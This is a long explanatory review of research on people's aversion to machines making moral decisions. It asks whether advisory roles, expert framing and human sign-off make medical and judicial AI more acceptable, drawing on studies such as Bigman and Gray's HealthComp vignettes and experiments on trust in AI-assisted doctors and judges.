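# Advisory roles and human oversight as remedies for moral aversion to machines

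## The aversion and the proposed remedies

Moral aversion to machines is the tendency to judge a moral decision less acceptable when a machine makes it than when a human does. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports a widely cited set of experiments on this aversion. One of the stories used is about Jason, a child who has been hit by a car. He is stable, but the damage to his spinal cord will probably leave him paralysed for life. A new operation could repair it, with a 5% chance of killing him. There is little time, and nobody can reach his parents. In one version of the story a doctor decides to operate, and in the other a computer system called HealthComp does. Readers find the decision less acceptable when HealthComp makes it, even when the operation succeeds and Jason recovers.

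HealthComp has the decider role in this story, so its output is the decision. One common proposal for reducing the objection is to give it an advisory role instead. HealthComp would recommend surgery, and Dr. Jones would make the final decision by approving, changing or rejecting the recommendation, an act called the sign-off. Another proposal, expert framing, leaves HealthComp in charge but describes it to people as highly competent, for example by stating its success rate. Bigman and Gray briefly tried both remedies in the same paper, and also tried giving HealthComp an emotional voice. Such remedies understandably appeal to a hospital, court or army that wants to use a machine and expects complaints.

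### How researchers measure the objection

Jason's story comes from a vignette experiment, in which people judge short stories, or vignettes, that differ only in the features under test. For most of their studies, Bigman and Gray recruited about 240 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read a randomly assigned version of the story. The researchers excluded anyone who did not correctly answer simple questions about it, such as who had made the decision.

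Each participant saw only one decider, an arrangement known as separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people see both options side by side. The choice of design can change people's answers considerably, because someone who reads only about HealthComp has to imagine the alternative.

The main measure is a permissibility rating, a score for how acceptable it is that a given agent makes the decision. Participants marked their agreement with three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

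- It is appropriate for this agent to make these decisions.
- This agent should be the one to make these decisions.
- This agent should be forbidden from making these decisions.

The researchers reversed the scores on the last statement so that a higher score always means more acceptance. The three statements differ slightly in meaning. Someone could think it fine for HealthComp to decide but deny that it *should be the one* to decide, because that wording is closer to a preference than a permission. Still, people's answers to the three were correlated closely enough to justify a single score.

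The table gives the average ratings for parole, surgery and drone strikes. The last column is Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers conventionally treat 0.5 as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one.

| Decision | Machine | Human | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, no outcome given (Study 2) | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Surgery, child dies (Study 3) | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
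| Surgery, child recovers (Study 6) | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |
| Drone strike kills four children and misses its target (Study 4) | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined (Study 5) | 1.90 | 3.53 | about 1.5 |

The paper reports an effect size of 1.26 for Study 4, but its averages and spreads give about 1.17. For Study 5 it reports a different statistic, so the effect size of 1.5 is calculated from the averages and spreads. Neither adjustment changes the overall findings much. Study 1, on driving decisions, found a gap as large as the one for parole.

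The good outcomes matter most here because they address the suspicion that people object to machines only because they expect them to choose badly. In Study 5, a successful strike, which killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders, raised the ratings of both the officer and the computer, but the gap between them did not shrink by a statistically reliable amount. In the surgery studies, HealthComp was rated 2.71 for saving Jason, and Dr. Jones was rated 2.81 for an operation that killed him. This comparison deserves only modest weight because it draws on two separate studies with slightly different wording, but it suggests that people rate a machine after a good result about the same as a doctor after a bad one.

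The wording of Studies 3, 4 and 5 is open to criticism because participants read that the human had a great capacity for compassion and that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which comes close to telling them what to object to. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated Study 4 without those phrases, and Study 6 also left them out. In the repeat of Study 4, the computer was still rated lower than the officer (1.65 versus 2.77, d = 1.03), so the wording may have widened the gap but did not create it.

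Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to people's perception that machines can neither fully think nor feel.

These are the views of North American onlookers with nothing at stake, and they date from 2018, well before most people had talked to a capable AI system. At least one form of the aversion has persisted. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants and found that people trusted AI systems less than humans as sources of moral advice. Even participants who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human adviser. Limiting a machine to an advisory role may therefore not remove the objection. The finding doesn't settle the question, because the studies compared AI advisers with human advisers, and the remedy only has to be more acceptable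 than letting a machine decide.

### Degrees of machine involvement

"Adviser" and "decider" are two points on a longer scale. In Jason's case it might run as follows:

1. Information. HealthComp estimates the risk of death at 5% and stops there. Dr. Jones works out what to do.
2. Recommendation. HealthComp advises operating, and Dr. Jones decides with that advice in front of him. This is the advisory role.
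3. Decision subject to human approval. HealthComp selects the operation, which goes ahead once Dr. Jones approves it.
4. Decision alone. HealthComp orders the operation and nobody has to agree. This is the decider role.

Everything short of "decision alone" keeps a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect until a human has approved or made it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that letting a machine act unless somebody stops it is a different kind of arrangement from requiring approval, although an influential scale from automation research places the two one step apart. They compare required approval to a gate and a veto to a switch. If Dr. Jones is called away and does nothing, the operation doesn't happen when his approval is required, but it goes ahead when he only has ten minutes to object. A veto window therefore belongs with "decision alone",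 even if a human is watching.

The line between recommendation and approval is much blurrier. A doctor who always takes the advice and a doctor who always clicks "approve" end up performing the same operations. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is, so a reflexive signature is enough to put a human in the loop. The same difficulty also arises for designers of newer systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, by the role left to the user. For the level at which the user is an "approver", it lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as a question for designers. A system's place on the scale shows who has to act before a decision takes effect, but very little about how far that person's action depends on the machine.

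### Acceptance and influence

A remedy can therefore succeed or fail at two separate things, raising acceptance and reducing the machine's influence. Researchers measure acceptance by asking onlookers, who read about Jason, how permissible the arrangement is. Onlookers cannot tell them how much the machine influences decisions, so to measure that, researchers have to vary what the machine recommends to the people who decide and record what those people choose.

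The influence of advice is how much the human's final choice changes when the machine's recommendation changes. In the simplest case it is a subtraction:

influence = (share who operate when the machine advises surgery) − (share who operate when it advises against)

Suppose doctors operate on 80 of 100 children like Jason when HealthComp recommends surgery, and on 30 of 100 when it recommends against. The influence of the advice is then 50 percentage points. This measure ranges from zero, if every doctor ignored the machine, to 100, if the machine decided alone.

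There is good reason to doubt that people who dislike machine decisions also resist machine advice. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. In most versions of the task, some of the donations were real. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. In the first experiment, 17% handed the choice to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, which used larger and more representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.32%.

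This result is compatible with Bigman and Gray's, though it looks like the reverse. Most people in the donation experiments kept the decision, and the human they could delegate to was an anonymous participant with no special competence, a weaker alternative than Dr. Jones. The experiments do show that preferences can shift when a person carries the responsibility. Participants delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (29.74% against 25.92%), and to a human less often (15.93% against 20.67%). People facing a real choice with an AI available also rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-justification, because thinking well of the machine makes it easier to pass on the responsibility. If they are right, a doctor under pressure may rely on HealthComp more than an onlooker would like or expect.

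AI advice can also influence people who prefer human judgment. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas in which AI recommendations that included reasons swayed participants about as much as human social pressure did, while recommendations without reasons swayed them less. The paper calls for larger and more diverse samples, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

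A remedy can change people's acceptance of the machine, the machine's influence on the decision, or both, so there are four possible results. It may raise acceptance and lower influence, which is presumably what people want when they ask for a human to have the last word. It may raise acceptance but leave influence unchanged, so that the public is reassured while HealthComp still determines what happens to Jason. It may lower influence without raising acceptance, so that Dr. Jones uses his own judgment but onlookers still object. Or it may do neither, in which case the hospital has used a doctor's time without benefit.

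Expert framing isn't even meant to reduce HealthComp's influence. A doctor who learns that HealthComp has an excellent record has a reason to follow it more closely, which isn't necessarily bad. If HealthComp chooses better than Dr. Jones, every reduction in its influence may lead to more deaths, so a sign-off can't be judged only by how much influence HealthComp has.

### Nominal and effective oversight

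Human oversight can also be tested by its effect on errors. It is nominal if outcomes are nearly the same as if the machine decided alone, and effective if the person signing off corrects more of the machine's errors than they introduce of their own.

Suppose HealthComp gets 10 of 100 cases wrong. If Dr. Jones approves every recommendation, all 10 errors remain and his oversight is nominal. If he corrects four errors and wrongly overturns one good recommendation, there are seven errors and his oversight is effective. But if he corrects the same four and overturns nine good recommendations, there are 15 errors. His role is then more than nominal, because he has changed 13 outcomes, but patients are worse off than they would have been with HealthComp alone.

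Counting errors is a simplification, because some errors are far worse than others. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge how effective oversight is by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. By that standard, a doctor who prevents one death but causes two needless delays has probably done well, even though the number of errors has gone up. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also stress that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

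Approval rates alone cannot show whether a hospital's doctors are overseeing a machine carefully. A doctor who approves 98% of its recommendations may be careless, or may be careful and working with a machine that is nearly always right. Only the doctor's responses to wrong recommendations can distinguish these cases. Following a wrong recommendation when the error could have been noticed is called automation bias, and a study must include some wrong recommendations to detect it.

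Effective oversight also depends on the overseer's situation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For Dr. Jones, this would mean that he can stop the operation, understands enough about HealthComp and Jason to know when he should, is in a fit state to act on his own judgment, and is trying to protect the child rather than clear a queue. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act partly overlaps with these conditions. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay alert to automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

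When those conditions fail, the human may still take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews experiments in which a partly automated car and its driver both fail to avoid a crash, and people typically blame the driver most. This evidence comes mainly from driving and may not apply to hospitals. If it does, a nominal sign-off would make Dr. Jones answerable for a decision that HealthComp effectively made.

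## Doctors advised by machines

In their Study 7, Bigman and Gray used Jason's story again and asked 100 people who should decide about his surgery: HealthComp, Dr. Jones, or Dr. Jones advised by HealthComp. Four people chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones advised by HealthComp. They conclude that most people will accept a machine's involvement in a moral decision as long as the machine doesn't make the decision.

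### A choice among three deciders

Bigman and Gray compared these counts with an even split, in which each option would attract a third of the choices. The chi-square statistic measures how far the actual counts lie from the expected ones. For each option, it takes the difference between the two counts, squares it and divides by the expected count. The total is the sum over the options:

(4 − 33.3)² / 33.3 + (32 − 33.3)² / 33.3 + (64 − 33.3)² / 33.3 = 25.813 + 0.053 + 28.213 = 54.08

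(The terms use an exact third of 100 rather than 33.3.) If people chose at random among three options, a total above 5.99 would occur less than 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a total of 54.08.

Comparing the counts with random choice is a weak test, though. The statistic would still be 54.08 if 64 people had wanted Dr. Jones alone and 32 had wanted him advised. Nearly half of it comes from HealthComp's unpopularity as sole decider, which the earlier studies had already established. A more useful test covers only the 96 people who wanted a doctor to decide, leaving out the four who chose HealthComp. They preferred the advised doctor by 64 to 32. Against an expected 48 each, the chi-square is 10.67, above the threshold of 3.84 for two options. The preference for an advised doctor over an unaided one is therefore probably real as well.

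Its size is less certain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 64% is

0.64 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.64 ± 0.094

or roughly 55% to 73%. That is a majority at either end, but a slim one at the lower end. The interval covers only sampling error, and Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of any public.

More importantly, Study 7 did not measure moral aversion as the other studies did. Participants picked the arrangement they liked best and gave no permissibility ratings, so someone who picked Dr. Jones alone might still have found the advised doctor acceptable. Bigman and Gray treat the 32 people who wanted only a doctor as a sign of "tenacious aversion", but those people may just have thought the advice would add nothing.

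Bigman and Gray did not randomly assign people to judge different roles, so the study cannot isolate the effect of moving HealthComp from decision-maker to adviser. Each participant evaluated all three options together, which makes the advised doctor look like a compromise between the other two, and people can find a compromise attractive in itself.

Participants also could not choose a doctor advised by a second doctor. Dr. Jones keeps his own judgment and gains some information from HealthComp, so people may just want him to have a second opinion from any source. If most of the 64 would have switched to a human adviser, the result would reflect a wish for more information and a willingness to accept it from HealthComp.

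Bigman and Gray call Study 7 "relatively inconclusive" and say they included it for transparency. They took its sample size from a different study, which they dropped from the paper during peer review. In their general discussion, they go a little further and say that an advisory role "somewhat lessened" the aversion. The data support the narrower claim that hardly anyone wanted HealthComp to decide and most people wanted Dr. Jones to have its advice.

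### Supporting or replacing a physician

Later medical experiments vary the machine's role directly and are better designed than Study 7 to isolate its effect. But they are indirect evidence about moral aversion, because most measure trust or willingness to use a service rather than permissibility, and their patients have conditions such as rashes and moles instead of facing Jason's dilemma.

The early evidence was encouraging. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were reluctant to use automated healthcare and would pay less for it. They attributed this largely to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient. In their ninth study, the resistance disappeared when the AI supported a physician's decision instead of replacing it. (Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) replied that the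 general preference for a human held in these data only when both providers had equal records, and reversed when people knew that the AI performed better.)

A summary by NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, describes the remedy slightly differently, as an automated provider that offers additional input from a physician. In it, Bonezzi recommends that physicians "verify and endorse" the AI's recommendations. That is closer to approving a machine's decision than to taking its advice, and the difference helps explain the later results.

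They also depend on what the advised doctor is compared with. An advised doctor can be more acceptable than a machine alone but less acceptable than a doctor alone. The comparison with a doctor alone may matter more for a hospital that already has doctors.

People usually respond better to a machine's advice when a human is involved than when the machine works alone. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, showed 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel four results from a simulated app that assesses photographs of moles, two from AI alone and two from AI supervised by a dermatologist. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.7 for the AI alone and 76.9 with supervision. Supervision also multiplied the odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice by 1.7. Following the advice could mean seeing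 a doctor promptly after a high-risk result or not making an appointment after a low-risk one, so supervision seems to have made the app both more persuasive and more reassuring. The participants' average age was 62.5, and about a fifth had already had skin cancer, which makes them closer to real patients than most online samples. The experiment had no condition with a dermatologist working alone.

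Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, put a size on the value of a clinician relative to other safeguards. They asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits about a rash. AI analysed a photograph of the rash in every visit, and the researchers randomly varied six other features. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a visit:

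| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
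| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |

Adding a clinician thus had about the same effect as raising the AI from below a general practitioner's standard to that standard. Bracic and colleagues treat the clinician's presence as a human in the loop, but participants were told only that a clinician was there, not that the clinician could overrule the AI. Some people may have wanted somebody to answer questions or look at the rash properly, so the 18.4 points probably include more than the value of a sign-off.

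In the survey experiment *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), telling people that a health professional would oversee an AI device raised the odds that they intended to use it by 47% and cut the odds that they wanted a second opinion by 25%. But oversight did not reliably raise trust in the device's results, while expert endorsement and high performance did. Perhaps people become more willing to use a device, without trusting it more, when someone else is responsible for checking it.

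The clearest negative result comes from Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They ran two experiments, one with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and one with 1,230 people representative of the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same four exchanges, on giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Only the stated author of the advice differed: a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised and supplemented. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them, so only the third label was accurate.

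In the first experiment, people considered the advice more reliable when they believed a doctor had written it than when they believed it came from a chatbot (d = 0.28) or from a chatbot with a doctor's revision (d = 0.29). The gaps for empathy were almost identical, at 0.27 and 0.26. These effects are small, but the doctor's revision did not reduce them. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow advice when they believed AI was involved. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand, which suggests that they weren't marking down everything about it. It also didn't reliably change how many people saved a link to the supposed platform (19.3% for the doctor, 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the combination).

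The method of comparison may partly explain why a doctor's involvement helped in the Dutch experiment but not in this one. The Dutch participants each saw results with and without supervision, so they could notice that one had an extra safeguard. Reis and colleagues gave each person a single label, and someone who reads about "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented" by a doctor may mainly remember the chatbot. The tasks may also matter, since a specialist's check has more obvious value for a suspicious mole than for advice about smoking. Neither explanation has direct experimental support, but real patients usually meet one arrangement at a time, as the participants in the 2024 experiments did.

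The label also put the doctor in the weaker position of revising advice the chatbot had written. That is closer to approving a machine's decision than to hearing a machine's recommendation, as Dr. Jones did. Reis and colleagues cite other research in which people trusted a human–AI combination more when they were assured that humans would unequivocally remain the decision-makers. A label saying only that a doctor was involved may therefore be too vague to reassure anybody.

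In a 2026 experiment reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice from a nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more than its source.

### The cost to the doctor's standing

Study 7 had no way of detecting whether HealthComp's advice would make people think less of Dr. Jones. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 1,276 American adults, each of whom saw fictitious advertisements for family doctors. For one group the advertisements did not mention AI. For the other three they mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctors from 1 to 5:

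| Average rating | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI use lowered every rating. The effects were small, from d = 0.16 for the rated competence of doctors who used AI for administration to d = 0.41 for willingness to book with doctors who used it for treatment. The effects did not differ reliably between the three kinds of AI use.

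People were still less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI only for paperwork (d = 0.28), even though such a doctor hands over no medical judgment. If some of this reluctance is a reaction to AI use itself, leaving the final decision to a human won't remove it. However, the comparison group saw no mention of any technology, so people may be wary of a family doctor who advertises software of any kind. An advertisement that mentioned some other new tool would have helped to separate the two explanations. Participants also knew nothing else about these doctors, so one line about AI probably influenced them more than it would have with a doctor they had seen for years.

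Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether AI advice reduces patients' trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, suspected that the effect depends on what the AI does and when the doctor looks at it. Their first experiment asked 489 people in Germany to imagine themselves as patients in four consultations with an eye doctor. In one version, the doctor worked without AI. In another, AI highlighted features in the retinal images and the doctor interpreted them. In a third, the AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The doctor always made the final diagnosis, and participants did not learn whether the AI had agreed.

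On a seven-point scale, average trust in the medical decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness followed the same pattern (5.33, 5.40 and 4.93). Highlighting did not measurably reduce trust, but a suggested diagnosis did. People who read about the suggested diagnosis also worried more that the doctor would neglect their individual circumstances, the concern Longoni and colleagues had identified. This effect disappeared when the researchers included the people they had excluded for misremembering how the doctor used AI. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ reliably between the three versions.

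In Study 7, HealthComp is like the less popular system because it recommends a course of action rather than showing Dr. Jones something on a scan. By that standard, the form of help that loses the least trust is information without a recommendation, which is a more limited role than advising.

The second experiment, with 570 people, varied the timing. In one workflow the doctor looked at the medical images and the AI's output together, and in the other the doctor assessed the images first. When the doctor looked at everything together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the decisions by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor judged first, the gap was only about 0.18 points and no longer statistically reliable. The regression results imply these averages:

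| AI support | Doctor sees images and AI output together | Doctor judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Suggests a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.36 |

In both workflows, the machine gave the same kind of suggestion and the same doctor made the final decision. Changing only the order removed most of the negative effect of involving AI. A worry that the machine's suggestion will steer the doctor explains this much better than a mere dislike of AI in the consulting room. Timing had a similar effect on how trustworthy the doctor seemed. Its effect on willingness to follow the advice was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

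Schaffernak and colleagues recruited mostly young adults who combined work with part-time study, with an average age of about 25. Eye clinics are also a favourable setting for AI that reads images. A more practical difficulty is that patients may not notice the distinction. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 10% of respondents for misremembering what kind of AI support the doctor had used and another 13% for misremembering the order. Including them did not change the overall pattern, but these respondents had just read four detailed descriptions of the consultation, far more information than a patient gets from seeing a doctor glance at a screen.

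*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), a US survey of 524 adults, also suggests that people care whether the doctor or the AI makes the diagnosis first. Asked which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis, 62.8% chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise. Another 26.7% chose a doctor who made the diagnosis and then consulted AI for a second opinion, more than three times the 7.8% who chose AI making the first diagnosis with a doctor checking it.

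The survey's main result is nearly the reverse of Study 7's, where 64% wanted the advised doctor and 32% the doctor alone. The questions differ too much for this to show that Americans have turned against medical AI since 2018. Bigman and Gray asked who should make one particular decision, while the survey asked which process people trusted most. The survey also described two ways of using AI, which may have made the risks more vivid. It did not offer a machine acting alone, an option that makes an advised doctor look cautious by comparison. The contrast does show that the 64% is not a stable measure of public support for advised doctors, since a reasonable change of wording and setting can turn that majority into a minority.

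### Why people want a human to decide last

People's explanations fit the results on timing. Schaffernak and colleagues collected 2,607 written answers across their two experiments, and many respondents to the first worried that doctors would rely too heavily on AI. One imagined a stressed doctor passing on the AI's recommendation just to get through the work. Several suggested that doctors should record their own diagnosis before seeing the machine's, to avoid being "primed by the AI's suggestion". The researchers had not yet tested this idea. In the American survey, 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future physicians might depend too much on AI.

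These people want the doctor to have formed a view that the machine could not have influenced, and they suspect that a busy doctor may not bother. Requiring a doctor to approve every result does not resolve their doubts, which are as much about the doctor as about the machine.

Other respondents wanted a human at the end of the process because they thought that someone has to fit a general recommendation to the individual patient, and that a doctor can consider the whole person. They doubted that an AI could recognise what was unusual about a case, and some would have let it sort images but not evaluate them.

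Kidney allocation, where someone must choose which patient receives a scarce organ, is closer to a moral dilemma than an eye examination is. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted cautious use with significant human oversight. Their uncertainty about their own judgments may help explain that caution. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgments, with some noting that more information about the patients might change their minds. Keswani and colleagues argue that current AI models of moral judgment miss this because they assume stable preferences. A person who makes the final decision can still reconsider when new facts about a patient emerge. Twenty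 interviews can't show how common these views are, but they do show that people can want oversight without rejecting AI.

Some people worry about how they will be treated, whoever makes the decision. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, gathered the views of 20 people in Britain, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. As an example, the researchers described DAISY, a prototype that questions emergency patients, takes their vital signs and suggests possible conditions. A practitioner then approves, amends or rejects the suggestions, so the system already includes human oversight. Participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI in general, but all had concerns, including loss of autonomy, alienation, lower standards of care and decisions that nobody could explain to them. A doctor who approves DAISY's findings from another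 room might catch a mistaken diagnosis, but the patient would still have spent the visit answering questions on a tablet.

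## Judges who use machine advice

In some American states, an algorithm already recommends what a judge should do when setting bail or passing sentence. The aversion seems at least as strong here as in medicine, since parole produced a larger gap than surgery in Bigman and Gray's experiments. Courts also have a particular reason to care how their decisions look, as the psychologist Tom Tyler's research suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Researchers who study judges therefore tend to ask about fairness and legitimacy rather than permissibility, which Bigman and Gray asked about.

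### Human, AI and hybrid judges

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people online to rate the fairness of a legal decision. They varied whether participants were told that a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together had made it. Participants rated the AI judge's decisions lower on procedural and interactional fairness, but the hybrid judge's decisions much like the human's.

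Procedural fairness concerns how a court reaches its decision. A fair procedure relies on accurate information, limits bias, lets the people affected have their say and leaves room to correct mistakes. Interactional fairness concerns how the court treats people, such as whether the judge is respectful and gives an honest explanation. A judge could follow a fair procedure, reading the whole file, hearing both lawyers and obeying every rule, and still treat the defendant unfairly by sneering and refusing to explain the ruling.

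The hybrid result is encouraging for the advisory role, but failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that there is none. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 88 people. The standard error of the gap between two such groups, in standard deviations, is

√(1/88 + 1/88) = 0.15

so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.30 on either side of the observed gap. Even if the human and hybrid judges had received identical average ratings, the data would be compatible with a real penalty of 0.3 standard deviations for the hybrid. In the first medical experiment by Reis and colleagues, advice from a chatbot with a doctor's revision lost 0.29 standard deviations of perceived reliability. A study of this size could easily miss a penalty like that.

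To show that people find two judges equally fair, researchers must decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Narrowing the confidence interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take about 770 people in each group.

### A larger experiment on bail and sentencing

For *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied entirely on expertise, used an AI tool along with expertise, or relied entirely on the tool. All three versions had a human judge, so the last one describes nominal human oversight rather than an AI judge.

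Participants rated the fairness of the procedure and the judge's legitimacy, roughly whether they saw the judge's authority as rightful. They also chose from a list the words that fitted the story, and the researchers added a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and subtracted one for each negative word, such as "biased". The last column gives Cohen's d for the difference between the first two judges, calculated from the reported averages and spreads.

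| Measure | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only | d, expertise only against expertise and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 0.20 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 | 0.19 |
| Words chosen | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 | 0.40 |

All the differences between the three judges were statistically reliable. The judge who used AI alongside expertise scored lower on every measure than the judge who relied on expertise alone, but the drop was much smaller than for the judge who relied on AI alone. Combining the two closed 56% of the gap between the other judges in legitimacy, 61% in procedural justice and 72% in chosen words.

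The gaps in legitimacy and procedural justice are probably underestimates. Most of the questions were about judges in general, such as whether "judges are fair and impartial", and one short story is unlikely to change someone's view of the whole profession. The word list was about the judge in the story, which may be why it shows an effect twice as large.

### Differences by race

Fine and colleagues report that Black participants saw more fairness in AI-assisted decisions than White and Hispanic participants did. Their average ratings of procedural justice suggest something more complicated:

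| Participants and decision | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, bail | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Black, sentencing | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| Hispanic, bail | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| Hispanic, sentencing | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| White, bail | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
| White, sentencing | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |

Every group of participants gave the judge who combined expertise and AI almost the same average rating, between 3.32 and 3.38. Black participants differed mainly in that they rated the judge who used expertise alone higher and were more tolerant of a judge who left sentencing entirely to AI. Because they rated expertise alone higher, their penalty for adding AI to it was the largest, at 0.12 points for bail and 0.27 for sentencing, compared with 0.04 or less among White participants. Black participants made up a third of the sample but accounted for nearly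 three quarters of its average penalty.

This pattern is only suggestive. Each cell of the table has about 100 people, and the overall test of whether race changed reactions to the three judges fell short of significance for both legitimacy (p = 0.18) and procedural justice (p = 0.09). For procedural justice, but not for legitimacy, there was a reliable three-way interaction, meaning that the racial pattern differed between bail and sentencing. It is therefore too simple to say that Black Americans are more open to AI in court, and for the advisory role the averages lean the other way.

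People who believed that judges trusted AI also trusted it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black participants. The researchers take this as a sign that a judge's endorsement can shape public trust. But they did not randomly vary how much the judge trusted AI, so the link could equally arise because people who like a technology assume that judges like it too.

### Why the two experiments disagree

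One experiment found that people treat an AI-assisted judge much like an unaided one, and the other found a penalty. Sample size alone could produce that disagreement. If the larger experiment's averages for procedural justice are exactly right, the true gap is 0.19 standard deviations for a judge who combines AI with expertise and 0.43 for a judge who relies on AI alone. A study with 88 people in each group would detect the larger gap about 81% of the time and the smaller one about 24% of the time. The most likely result would be what Demir and colleagues found, a clear penalty for relying on AI alone and no detectable penalty for combining it with expertise.

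The calculation assumes that the two experiments measured the same thing, which they didn't quite. They differed in whether they asked about a particular decision or mostly about judges in general, and in whether the judge was an AI or a human who deferred completely to a tool. Still, the calculation shows that both sets of results could be sound.

The best evidence comes from a much larger study, and it mostly supports the hybrid judge, a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final authority. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm or a hybrid judge. People considered the algorithm less fair than the human, and the hybrid procedure eliminated that gap.

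With a sample of that size, the researchers are unlikely to have missed a substantial penalty. The wording of the stories may explain part of the difference. Their human made the final decision, not the algorithm, whereas the judge in the bail and sentencing stories consulted a tool and also took expertise into account, so it was less clear who was in charge. The doctor-and-chatbot label in the experiments by Reis and colleagues was similarly vague.

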